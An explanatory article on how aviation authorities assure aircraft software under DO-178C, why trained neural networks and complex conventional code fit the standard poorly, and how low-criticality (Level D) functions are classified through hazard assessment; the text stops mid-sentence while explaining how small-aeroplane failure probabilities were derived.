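# Alternative software assurance for low-criticality aircraft functions, including machine learning

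## How aircraft software is approved and how the demands scale with risk

Alternative software assurance is any accepted way of justifying aircraft software other than the usual one, which is to meet the objectives of DO-178C. This standard, published by the American body RTCA in 2011, covers how developers plan, write, check and keep track of their code. It is poorly suited to trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from data rather than a written design, and to some very complex conventional programs. Aviation authorities will consider other evidence, especially where a failure would do little harm. How open they are to it depends on what the function does and the type of aircraft.

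### From a rule to a standard

Airworthiness rules for aircraft systems concern equipment and its failures, whatever technology the equipment uses. The central rule for large aeroplanes in the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal regulations, requires a manufacturer to show that equipment works properly once installed and that failures with worse effects are less likely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, expects rules of this kind to be adequate for trained neural networks too, according to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan for admitting machine learning to aircraft. The difficulty for an applicant is therefore finding an agreed method of showing that a neural network complies.

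Regulators call such a method a means of compliance, and they seldom write one from scratch. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that industry bodies such as SAE International, RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE write technical standards. The regulator recognises some of them in advisory circulars, and each applicant then agrees with the regulator on which standards to use. Neither the standards nor the circulars are legally binding. The FAA's circular for section 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, and the agency undertakes to consider other methods that an applicant presents.

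Three industry documents cover the work from the whole aircraft down to the code. ARP4761 describes methods for assessing safety. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned, and grade the consequences. Under ARP4754, which covers aircraft and system development, they use these grades to assign an assurance level to each piece of hardware or software, though this step has its own difficulties in practice. DO-178C applies to the software once its level has been set.

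DO-178C contains no safety analysis. Developers who follow it take the requirements from the system engineers as given, so a program can satisfy all its requirements and still be the wrong program if those requirements were wrong. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, lists the standard's reliance on a separate safety process first among its observations.

The FAA notes that engineers have traditionally caught design mistakes in simple equipment through exhaustive testing and inspection. That approach does not work for complex or highly integrated systems, because nobody can list every state the system might enter or because the tests would be too many to run. The agency therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. How rigorous that work should be depends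 on how severe a malfunction could be.

### Failure conditions, levels and objectives

A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it when a function stops working or works incorrectly. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five grades, each with a matching software level. The table also lists the number of DO-178C objectives at each level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the counts as 71, 69, 62 and 26 for Levels A to D. Rapita Systems, a verification-tool company, publishes the same figures and lists no objectives for Level E.

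| Failure condition | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour (large aeroplanes) | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
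| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload, such as a routine flight plan change; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most, as when passenger entertainment fails | No requirement | E | 0 |

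The probabilities apply to failure conditions, and they suit parts that wear out better than coding mistakes. A coding mistake is present from the first flight and has an effect whenever particular inputs trigger it. For software, the rigour of the assurance level is therefore used in place of a measured failure rate. For minor failure conditions, applicants do not have to calculate probabilities even for hardware, because the FAA regards current large aeroplanes as meeting the figure through ordinary industry practice.

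An objective in DO-178C is a result that the developer must achieve, such as high-level requirements that are accurate and consistent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises the standard in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its guidance on airborne software, which describes the standard's contents as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and evidence that the objectives have been satisfied. EASA expects anyone using the standard to satisfy every objective at the assigned level, but Holloway and Graydon point out that an applicant may replace the suggested activities with others if the authority agrees. Tables in an annex summarise which objectives apply at each level. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) cautions that these tables are not a complete checklist, because compliance involves more than they contain.

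This arrangement predates 2011. RTCA issued the first DO-178 in 1982 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. The rewrite expanded the set of software levels and introduced the tables. DO-178C is an update of the 1992 text, and its committee was instructed to stay compatible with that text wherever it could. The scheme that developers of neural networks face is therefore, in outline, much older than deep learning.

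The number of objectives changes very unevenly between levels. Level A has two more objectives than Level B, which has seven more than Level C. In Holloway and Graydon's breakdown, three of those seven concern compatibility with the target computer, three concern verifiability, and one concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in the code. Levels A and B also require many more of the checks to be independent, meaning that someone other than the author of an item must verify it (Ansys, *What is DO-178C*). Level D has 36 fewer objectives than Level C, and most of the interest in alternative assurance at Level D comes from the objectives dropped there.

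### What disappears at Level D

A developer following DO-178C in full works in layers, starting from the system engineers' requirements. These become high-level software requirements, which state what the program must do. The high-level requirements become an architecture and low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them. The source code then becomes the executable program on the aircraft's computer. At each step, someone checks the new layer against the one above and records the links between them, which is called traceability.

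At Level D, the authority asks for very little evidence about the middle layers, such as low-level requirements and source code. The developer has no objective to produce, review or test against low-level requirements, or to review the source code or trace it to a requirement. Nor does the developer have to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. At higher levels, this measurement helps expose code that does something no requirement calls for. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (Holloway, 2015) lists written standards for requirements, design and coding among the things a Level D developer can omit. EASA adds that, for Level D software, the design description and source code are not part of the type design data, the approved definition of the product.

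At Level D, the developer must still show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and trace to them. Tests must check the executable program against every high-level requirement, using normal and abnormal inputs. The program must also work on the computer it will fly on. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 verification objectives in the whole standard, of which nine apply at Level D by their analysis. The other 17 Level D objectives concern planning (two), development (four), configuration management (six), quality assurance (two) and liaison with the authority (three), which confirms the total of 26.

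Some administrative requirements decrease more than others at lower levels. In Holloway and Graydon's breakdown, planning falls from seven objectives at Level C to two at Level D, and quality assurance also loses some objectives. Configuration management keeps all six of its objectives, which cover tasks such as labelling versions, reporting problems and archiving releases, but they apply to fewer documents at the lower levels. The liaison objectives are the same from Level D to Level A.

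### Process and product

Process-based assurance relies on how people developed and checked the software. Product-based evidence comes from testing, analysing or operating the finished software. DO-178C mixes the two, and Holloway and Graydon separated them by reconstructing the standard as an explicit argument for each level. At Level D, their main argument is that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the executable program satisfies those high-level requirements. A second argument concerns whether confidence in the main argument is justified.

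Under this sorting, eight of the 26 objectives at Level D support the main argument, fourteen support confidence in it, and four require only that something exist, such as an architecture or an executable program. Of the eight, three concern requirements and five concern the finished program and the data files loaded with it. So even at Level D, the lightest level that has objectives, most of what the developer shows the authority is a record of how the work was done.

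Regulators also review software through its development records. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which instruct certification staff, make sampling the primary means of assessing compliance. A reviewer might trace one system requirement through design and code to a test result, or examine the quality assurance records. The depth of review depends on the software level, the novelty of the technology and the applicant's experience with the standard.

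Higher levels provide more confidence in the same basic claim about the software. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, everything that separates Level A from Level B belongs to the confidence argument. They first placed the objectives about low-level requirements in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument, and several experts on the standard agreed. This is an interpretation, and another analyst could draw the line elsewhere. If it is right, an authority that accepts Level D software accepts the usual claim with less support, and a developer who cannot supply some of the usual support might reasonably offer a different kind.

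### The safety continuum

The demands on software depend on how severe the effects of a failure would be and on the kind of aircraft and operation. The FAA uses the term "safety continuum" for the spectrum of risk that society accepts across different aircraft and operations. Scheduled passenger service faces the strictest demands. Experimental research flights and small drones face the least strict, so a developer can try out a neural network on them without the assurance that an airline would need.

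The software level required for a given failure depends on the aircraft. On a large aeroplane, Level D corresponds to minor failure conditions. The FAA suggests that on a small uncrewed aircraft, Level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. The same failure on an airliner would normally count as catastrophic and require Level A. A low-criticality function is therefore one whose software belongs at Level D, but this normally implies that its failure would be minor at worst only on large aeroplanes.

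For machine learning, the FAA wants to start at the low end of both dimensions, for two reasons. First, companies and regulators can learn which assurance methods work on functions with minor failure conditions before moving up the levels. Second, assurance has to be sufficient for the risk, but an excessive burden on a harmless function raises its cost and discourages companies from building it. Fewer such functions would also mean less experience to learn from. The first reason assumes that lessons from mild failures carry over to severe ones. This is plausible for skills such as handling training data, but less obvious for rare and dangerous errors, which low-risk functions may give few chances to study.

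### Learned software and the bar for an alternative

The FAA also distinguishes learned software from learning software. Learned software is trained before release and then stays fixed, so engineers can assess that version before it flies, much as they would any other program, and monitor it in service. If the developer retrains the network on flight data, the result is a new version that needs its own assurance. Learning software keeps changing while it operates, so nobody can approve each version in advance, and the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The agency treats that as a research topic that may need new regulations. Durand and colleagues and Dmitriev and colleagues both leave learning software out of their proposals, and the alternative assurance methods discussed below likewise concern learned software, along with complex conventional code.

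Even if its behaviour is fixed, a neural network does not fit DO-178C, because its trained parameters cannot be traced individually to requirements. Alternative assurance addresses such cases by justifying the software without meeting the DO-178C objectives as written. This goes further than choosing unusual activities within the standard, which any applicant may propose. EASA allows it if the alternative meets the relevant regulations, ensures "an equivalent level of software safety", and receives the agency's approval for the particular product. FAA staff assume that an applicant will propose DO-178B or DO-178C, and the FAA warns staff that any other means may need additional policy and guidance for each project.

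Equivalence requires much less at Level D than at Level A. The developer of a low-criticality function has to match the assurance provided by 26 objectives, none of which involves code review or structural coverage. But judging whether other evidence provides the same assurance is harder than counting objectives. Holloway and Graydon found that, except in a few places, neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why meeting a given set of objectives should be enough. Holloway had earlier pointed out that when the reasons are implicit, it is hard to know what can be changed or removed without affecting the outcome.

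## Where the standard process fails on learned and complex software

Two industry reports cover most of the known conflicts between neural networks and DO-178C. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) lists eight difficulties in certifying machine learning for safety-critical aircraft systems. Redman, Ward and Carrico wrote it for the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research cooperative at Texas A&M University, and their project team included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA.

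The other report is SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) (AIR6988, issued by EUROCAE as ER-022). In it, a joint committee of the two bodies examined how and why existing standards could not be relied on for machine learning, to prepare for a new standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on that new standard, lists three ways a learned model differs from conventional software: it comes from data instead of knowledge and requirements, people cannot directly understand its design the way they can read conventional software, and nobody can trace its details to a function the way engineers trace code.

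### Requirements hidden in the data

DO-178C starts from written requirements, but for some learned functions nobody can write them in enough detail. A developer can require a camera system to recognise a vehicle on the runway, but cannot list the patterns of pixels that count as a vehicle. The only detailed requirements are the labelled images the developer collects, and training adjusts the network until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

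Redman and colleagues conclude that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A rule such as "warn when the fuel imbalance exceeds one tonne" defines the right answer for every pair of tank readings, while a training set defines it only for the examples it contains. The set may be incomplete or may not represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. Emergencies are especially hard to cover because they can take so many forms. Gaps are also hard to notice. If the developer collected no images of snow, tests drawn from the same collection will not include snow either.

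The problem is much smaller when the network imitates an existing calculation, because engineers can then work out the correct answer for any input they choose. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes simple functions for which a conventional method exists and developers use a network only to save memory or computing time. Perception is at the other extreme, since a person's label may be the only available definition of a correct answer.

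### Weights with no requirement of their own

In conventional development, someone can explain each step from a requirement down to the code. According to the FAA, training breaks this chain. The developer chooses the shape of the network and the training method, and an optimisation procedure then sets the weights to reduce the total error on the data. The trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements, but nobody derived it from the higher-level requirements. Programmers can trace the code that performs the arithmetic to a description of the network, but they cannot trace that description to those requirements.

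A weight has no fixed meaning. With the most common type of neuron, a developer can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias, halve its outgoing weights, and get exactly the same answers from the network. Redman and colleagues also note that developers can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance. Being able to remove that much of a conventional program would suggest that it contained functions nobody had asked for, but in a network this is an ordinary result of training.

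Code must also be traceable back to a requirement, which is one way to find functions that do not belong. Redman and colleagues consider this reverse trace impossible for a neural network whose weights and connections nobody can analyse. Cofer goes further and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant, because no neuron or line of the network's code represents a design choice made to meet a particular requirement. If Cofer is right, better tracing tools would not help. Level D requires no tracing below the high-level requirements, so this conflict mainly affects Levels A to C.

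### Coverage that one test can complete

Structural coverage is meant to show whether the tests have left part of the program unexercised. Suppose a function reports the difference in fuel, in tonnes, between an aircraft's left and right tanks. A programmer might write it like this:

```
def imbalance(left, right):
    if left > right:
        return left - right
    else:
        return right - left
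```

A test with 5 tonnes in the left tank and 3 in the right correctly returns 2, but it doesn't run the last line. The coverage report marks that line, so the developer learns that nobody has tested the case where the right tank is heavier.

A network of two neurons can do the same job:

```
def imbalance(left, right):
    n1 = max(0,  1.0*left - 1.0*right)
    n2 = max(0, -1.0*left + 1.0*right)
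    return n1 + n2
```

Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. With 5 and 3 tonnes, the first neuron gives 2 and the second gives 0, so the answer is 2 and the test passes. This time one test has run every line, achieving 100% statement coverage, although nobody has tried a heavier right tank.

Now suppose that training had produced 0.5 instead of 1.0 for the last weight of the second neuron:

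```
    n2 = max(0, -1.0*left + 0.5*right)
```

The same test still returns 2, because the second neuron's total is −3.5 and becomes zero. Coverage is still 100%. But with 3 tonnes on the left and 5 on the right, the second neuron's total is −0.5, which also becomes zero, and the function returns an imbalance of 0 instead of the correct 2 tonnes.

The stricter measure required at Levels A and B helps a little. Tests must take every decision in the code both ways, and each neuron contains a hidden decision about whether its total is above zero. Adding a test with 3 and 5 tonnes exercises both neurons on both sides of zero and exposes the faulty weight, but the tests can still miss other faults. If the second neuron's weights are −2.0 and 1.6, both tests pass with full decision coverage, yet the function returns 0 for tanks holding 8 and 10 tonnes. Level A also requires a check that each condition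 within a decision can independently change the outcome, but this adds nothing here because a neuron's decision has only one condition.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that large networks have the same weakness. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce full coverage. Conventional code often handles different situations in different lines, so a line that no test runs may point to an untested situation. A network uses the same few lines for every situation, and the differences in how it responds come from its weights. Developers usually keep the weights in a data file, so a network with millions of them may need only a short program to run it.

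### A design that nobody can read

Above Level D, DO-178C depends heavily on people reading one another's work. A reviewer could check the fuel example by reading it, because each neuron handles one case and the stray 0.5 looks suspicious. Reviewers quickly lose this ability as networks grow. The small network that Redman and colleagues use as an illustration has three inputs, three hidden layers of six neurons each and two outputs, and it already has 102 weights. A reviewer can confirm that the weights on the aircraft are the ones training produced, but has no basis for saying that one of them should have been larger.

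The data can be just as hard to review. Reviewers can check file formats, missing values and labels, but a network may respond to features that people do not notice. An image change too small for a person to see can lead to a wrong answer. Redman and colleagues warn that this could compromise human review, especially at the higher levels. Researchers have methods for probing what influences a network's answers, but in 2020 Redman's team described these as heuristics that engineers apply after training, and considered the problem unsolved.

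Safety engineers also carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part could fail and work out the consequences. The FAA cautions that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. They can still assume the worst possible output and study its effect on the aircraft. This may be enough for a low-criticality function, because even the worst output does little harm, but for a flight control function this assumption would usually lead to an unacceptable result.

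### Unintended behaviour

Tracing, coverage and review help to find unintended behaviour, but each is less effective on software produced by training. Cofer therefore treats unintended behaviour as the central problem and looks for it in three places: on new inputs that fall between the network's training examples, on familiar inputs that have been slightly disturbed, and near the edge of the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the network is meant to work.

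Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev analysed a collision-avoidance network from Boeing with Marabou, a program that searches mathematically for inputs that violate a stated property. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. No line of code was missing or superfluous, so structural coverage could not have revealed the fault.

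This kind of analysis is limited because someone must think of the property to check, and the calculations grow rapidly with the size of the network. Redman and colleagues describe an earlier program, Reluplex, that could handle a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. A simple network for reading handwritten digits may have 630,016 neurons, far more than Reluplex could handle. One later program ran up to 200 times as fast as Reluplex, and another outperformed that one by a factor of 20. These figures date from 2020 or before, so they illustrate the obstacle but may not reflect its present size.

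Learned software can also be wrong under ordinary conditions. Most trained models make some errors even on their test data, and Redman and colleagues accept that developers must expect occasional failures in use. This fits poorly with DO-178C, which requires someone to explain or correct any failure of a requirements-based test. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA would instead have applicants set measurable requirements for the model's error and the confidence in its output.

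### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful computers, using languages and tools that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment. The network then runs on an aircraft computer with far less capacity, often through different code. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this move can introduce subtle discrepancies. A more compact number format might round a weight from 0.337 to 0.34, for instance, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Later layers can magnify these tiny differences and change an answer that was close to a boundary, such as the threshold for a warning.

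This problem is easier to manage than the others, because even at Level D the developer must show that the program works on the computer it will fly on. Choosing what to compare is difficult, since the airborne program may pass all its own tests and still differ slightly from the model whose accuracy the developer measured. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that engineers cannot verify the match by examining one piece of hardware or software alone and must assess it after integration. One practical check is to run the same data through both versions and compare the outputs.

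Once training has ended, a neural network should give the same answer to the same input on the same computer. It is therefore misleading to describe these differences as evidence that such networks are random, as people sometimes do. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the joint committee, similarly attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs of learned software "neither random nor unpredictable". Redman and colleagues more cautiously suggest that claims of repeatability may be hard to trust when nobody fully understands the internal states. The more serious uncertainty is how the network will answer inputs that nobody has tried.

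### What the authorities have endorsed

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns in the two industry reports. In its roadmap, the FAA finds existing software guidance inadequate for learned implementations, and on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning it states that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in software or hardware at Levels A or B.

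EASA and the FAA agree more on the gap than on how to fill it. EASA began by writing general guidance for machine learning, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. The joint committee's new standard is meant to serve both agencies, but its first edition will go no higher than Level C. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report on work from 2021 to 2024, concludes that both assurance methods and certification processes still need significant advances.

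In its *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation*, the US Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, expects current certification to remain largely suitable for models that stay fixed after training. Its disagreement with the FAA may be smaller than it looks, because the FAA criticizes the detailed guidance on compliance, not the regulations themselves.

Redman and colleagues take a similar middle position on that guidance, which they call "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. DO-178C suits the ordinary code that loads the weights, performs the arithmetic and exchanges data with other equipment, but confidence in the trained model is still missing. That gap also affects the design of the wider system. Engineers often run identical software on several computers so that the function survives a hardware failure. This works only if the software is sound, because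 identical copies of a faulty network will make the same mistake at the same time.

### Complex conventional software

Some conventional software also fits the process badly, but for different reasons. Because people wrote the code and other people can read it, they could in principle write requirements for it, trace them to the code and measure meaningful coverage. But the records may not exist, or the work may cost far more than the function is worth.

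An open-source operating system may contain millions of lines of code that many contributors wrote over decades without the plans, requirements and review records that DO-178C calls for. The supplier of a commercial system may have better records but be unwilling to share them. An applicant can reconstruct the missing documents, but this may not add much confidence in the software, because requirements written after the code tend to describe what it does, including its mistakes.

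Multicore processors and highly integrated systems mainly make assurance more expensive. Programs running at the same time on a multicore processor compete for shared memory and can delay one another, so a program that works correctly alone may miss a deadline when it runs with others. When many functions share computers and data, a change to one can require engineers to check several others. Engineers know what evidence they need, but the number of combinations makes it expensive to collect.

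The FAA and EASA set up a joint task force in 2019 to consider alternative standards for conventional software and electronic hardware. Its main report, *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), covers alternatives to DO-178C and to DO-254, the corresponding hardware standard. The task force gives several reasons for wanting alternatives. Companies may wish to use components that suppliers developed under another industry's safety standard, and new techniques may need other methods. Companies had also complained that the current standards "can be prescriptive and burdensome", though the task force calls this feedback anecdotal.

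The task force asked what each activity in the existing standards achieves and why it should be done. It turned the answers into 20 criteria for judging other standards, which it calls an abstraction layer. Each criterion has a rationale and a list of points to evaluate, marked with the levels at which they apply. This partly supplies the reasons that Holloway and Graydon found missing from DO-178C. For example, a criterion on unintended functions is meant to provide an objective measure of when testing is complete and to rule out unexpected behaviour. For software, its evaluation points apply at Levels A to C but not at Level D.

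Another standard satisfies a criterion if it meets every evaluation point for the relevant level. Otherwise, someone must identify the gap and compensate for it. At Level D, the standard must still ensure that requirements capture all the software's functions and trace to the system requirements in both directions, and that tests completely cover the software requirements.

One EASA and FAA criterion deals directly with missing records, but only for hardware. Companies that design custom chips often buy ready-made circuit designs without full access to the supplier's development process. The criterion calls for an assessment of the design, its documentation and its known errors, and at Levels A to C, for reliable service experience in the specific use. If the supplier's data are insufficient, the buyer must define further work to reduce the risk of development errors. The same approach might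 suit an operating system with incomplete records, but none of the 20 criteria is specifically about bought-in software.

The task force excluded machine learning, and its criteria help explain why. They assume there are requirements that state the intended function, and nearly all of them begin with "a defined process ensures". Treating a network's weights as configuration data, the values that adapt a program to a particular aircraft, would not avoid the problem. Even at Level D, the EASA and FAA criterion for such data requires a means of defining the actual values and checking that they are complete and correct, which engineers can do for the capacity of a fuel tank but not for a single weight in a trained network.

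The criteria are also of limited use to a company with one product to approve. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) describes them as intended for standards bodies, industry associations and recognised working groups that publish their results. The agencies do not plan to apply them to individual products, because assessments might then differ between projects. The task force did try the criteria on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, but EASA explains that the trial served only to validate the criteria, and the agencies did not publish the results. The abstraction layer therefore offers a way to recognise a different development process, but is of little help to a developer whose software has no adequate process record.

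### Does following the process make software safe?

Both kinds of difficulty matter only if complying with the process is a good sign of safety. Redman and colleagues say that safety assessments, which rely on the software's assigned level instead of a measured failure rate, implicitly assume this.

Direct evidence for this assumption is hard to obtain. A fair test would compare failures in similar programs developed with and without the standard, or at different levels. Aviation provides few such comparisons because authorities expect almost all airborne software that affects safety to follow the standard or an equivalent. Different levels also apply to different functions, so a difference in failures between Level A and Level D software might reflect the functions rather than the process.

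Redman and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, which argues that testing alone cannot practically establish the necessary confidence in the most critical software. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer. For a rate of one failure in a thousand hours, the reference figure for minor failure conditions on large aeroplanes, about 3,000 hours, or four months, would be enough if the test conditions match those in service. The strongest reason for relying on process instead of measurement is therefore much weaker at Level D than at Level A.

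The usual reply is that the process has worked. Redman and colleagues judge that existing techniques have been "very effective at limiting design errors" in conventional software, and they think this arguably justifies leaving software out of the failure calculations. The EASA and FAA task force also considers that the current standards meet today's safety needs, and it based its criteria on them because they have a history of successful use.

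This record is good evidence that the aviation safety system as a whole works, but it cannot isolate the contribution of DO-178C, let alone show which of the standard's 71 objectives make a difference. The FAA credits the industry's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks in service. Backup equipment and trained crews also prevent software errors from becoming accidents. The record is a sound reason to keep using the standard for the conventional code it was written for, but a weak reason to insist on every objective for a neural network, because people developed the software behind the record in steps that others could follow.

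Doubts about the evidence for DO-178C do not make the alternatives stronger. Redman and colleagues, citing work by Graydon and Holloway, note that industry has no accepted, credible way to justify how much confidence a safety argument deserves. A new method also lacks a service record built over decades.

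## Establishing that a function is low-criticality

An applicant who wants to use lighter or unusual evidence must first show that the function belongs at Level D. Engineers do this with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic study of what each aircraft function does and what would happen if it failed. The applicant proposes a classification for every failure, and the FAA advises agreeing on the classifications with the authority early, because the later safety work depends on them.

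The assessment concerns the function, not the technology behind it. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are easy to summarise as false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions. Engineers can classify a function performed by a neural network in the same way, without understanding the network's weights.

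### From a function to a level

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), guidance for small aeroplanes, suggests classifications for several dozen functions. One is the cockpit display of electronic charts that show pilots how to approach an airport in cloud and how low they may descend.

Engineers first describe the function by what it gives the pilot, such as "show the approach chart for the selected airport" rather than "run the chart software." If the screen also marks the aircraft's position on the chart, that is a separate function with its own failures. The FAA wants a description specific enough to judge whether the equipment suits the crew's task.

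Engineers next list the ways the function can fail. The FAA's guide has three columns: total loss, loss of the main source, and misleading output or malfunction without warning. For the chart, these could be a blank screen with nothing to replace it, a blank screen when the pilot has a paper copy, and a wrong chart that looks normal. Engineers also consider functions that share equipment. For example, one screen may show charts, weather and traffic, and losing all three can be worse than losing any one.

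They then trace each failure through the phases of flight and record its effects on the aircraft, the crew and other people. If a chart goes blank in cruise, the pilot has time to find the information elsewhere, but on an approach in cloud the pilot may need the minimum altitude within seconds. For large aeroplanes, the FAA says that engineers calculating probabilities should usually treat conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as flight in cloud, as certain to occur, rather than lower a failure's probability because cloud is uncommon.

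Engineers classify each failure by its worst credible effect. The FAA notes that a failure is not necessarily catastrophic just because it could conceivably have catastrophic effects in extreme circumstances. For example, another instrument that shows the same information can reduce the severity, and bad weather can increase it. If the effects are complex, the applicant may need tests or simulation to confirm the classification.

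The most severe failure condition then sets the level. The FAA suggests that losing the chart is minor if the pilot has a backup and major in a "paperless cockpit". A misleading chart is major if it shows the aircraft's own position. Major failures normally require Level C for the main system, so adding a position symbol to an otherwise unchanged chart can move the software from Level D to Level C.

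If every failure of a function is minor, the applicant has little safety analysis left to do. The applicant reviews the design and installation to confirm that the function is independent of others, and may skip the formal hazard assessment if this review establishes the effects of failure. This saves work but leaves fewer chances to discover a wrong classification.

### Wrong output without a warning

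Misleading output is often worse than loss of output, because a pilot can see that a blank display is useless but may act on a plausible wrong value. The table gives some of the FAA's suggested classifications for small single-engine aeroplanes that fly on instruments.

| Function | Total loss | Misleading output without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust reverser position display | No effect | Major |
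| Terrain awareness and warning | Minor | Major |
| Engine thrust display | Minor | Hazardous |
| Altitude display | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Attitude display (pitch and roll) | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Fuel level display | Minor | Minor |

The fuel gauge is minor in both columns because pilots have to calculate their range and endurance when they plan a flight, which gives them a separate basis for questioning the gauge. These classifications are starting points, and the FAA warns against applying them to a particular aeroplane without further assessment.

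A warning alone can change the classification. In the FAA's worked example, a wrong attitude reading on one display is major if the pilot receives a warning and catastrophic if the pilot unknowingly follows the reading. If there is any chance the error would not be clear to the crew, the applicant has to treat the reading as misleading.

Misleading output is a particular concern with neural networks. A typical classifier assigns every input to one of the categories it was trained on, even if the input is unlike anything in its training data. It may give a wrong answer with high confidence where a conventional program would report an error.

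### One detector in two lighting systems

To study this problem, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024, *ML meets aerospace*) built a system at the University of Stuttgart that identifies devices plugged into a shared aircraft computer. Their test case was light-emitting diodes (LEDs) of four colours. The system measures how voltage varies with current, and a small neural network identifies the LED's colour from the resulting curve. Another network, an autoencoder, checks whether the curve resembles its training data. The computer then assigns lighting tasks to the identified LEDs.

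Luettig and colleagues considered two uses for the system: cabin lighting at Level D and emergency lighting at Level A. If the detector finds no devices, the lights do not work. For cabin lighting, they classified this as having no safety effect, because the emergency lights provide enough illumination. They classified a complete failure of this kind as hazardous for emergency lighting, which has no other lighting to fall back on.

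They did not separate the two uses when they classified wrong detections:

- Assigning the wrong colour has no safety effect.
- Reporting a working LED as broken is minor, because it only leads to early maintenance.
- Reporting a broken LED as working is major, because the light stays dark while the system counts on it.
- Treating some other device as an LED is catastrophic, because it could start a fire.

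The last case is a problem for the Level D classification. A fire would be just as dangerous if it started in the cabin lighting, so on a strict reading neither use qualifies for Level D. An applicant would need to rule out the fire by other means, for example with hardware that limits the current at each connector. The classifier could plausibly make this mistake. In tests, it misidentified every motor and every empty connector, usually with 100% confidence, and the design relied on the autoencoder to reject them.

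The Level A classification also needs care because it seems to depend on the catastrophic cases, since a hazardous failure would normally lead to Level B. The FAA also exempts failures covered by its emergency-lighting rule from the usual probability requirements, because it could not define suitable evacuation scenarios for the analysis. It accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The study illustrates well how use affects classification, but a US applicant could not simply copy its levels.

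### The same failure on different aircraft

The level also depends on the aircraft, because the FAA's guidance divides small aeroplanes into four classes and sets different requirements for each. In the table below, the number is the maximum allowed probability of the failure condition per flight hour. The first letter is the level for the primary system, and the second is the level for a secondary system (a backup that provides the same function).

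| Class and typical aeroplane | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: one piston engine, up to 6,000 lb (2,700 kg) | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁴, C / D | 10⁻⁵, C / D | 10⁻⁶, C / C |
| II: several piston engines or any turbine engines, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C / D | 10⁻⁶, C / C | 10⁻⁷, C / C |
| III: piston or turbine engines, over 6,000 lb | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C / D | 10⁻⁷, C / C | 10⁻⁸, B / C |
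| IV: commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C / D | 10⁻⁷, B / C | 10⁻⁹, A / B |

The FAA derived the Class I limit for catastrophic failures from accident records. Small single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of these accidents involved failures of the aeroplane's systems, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them:

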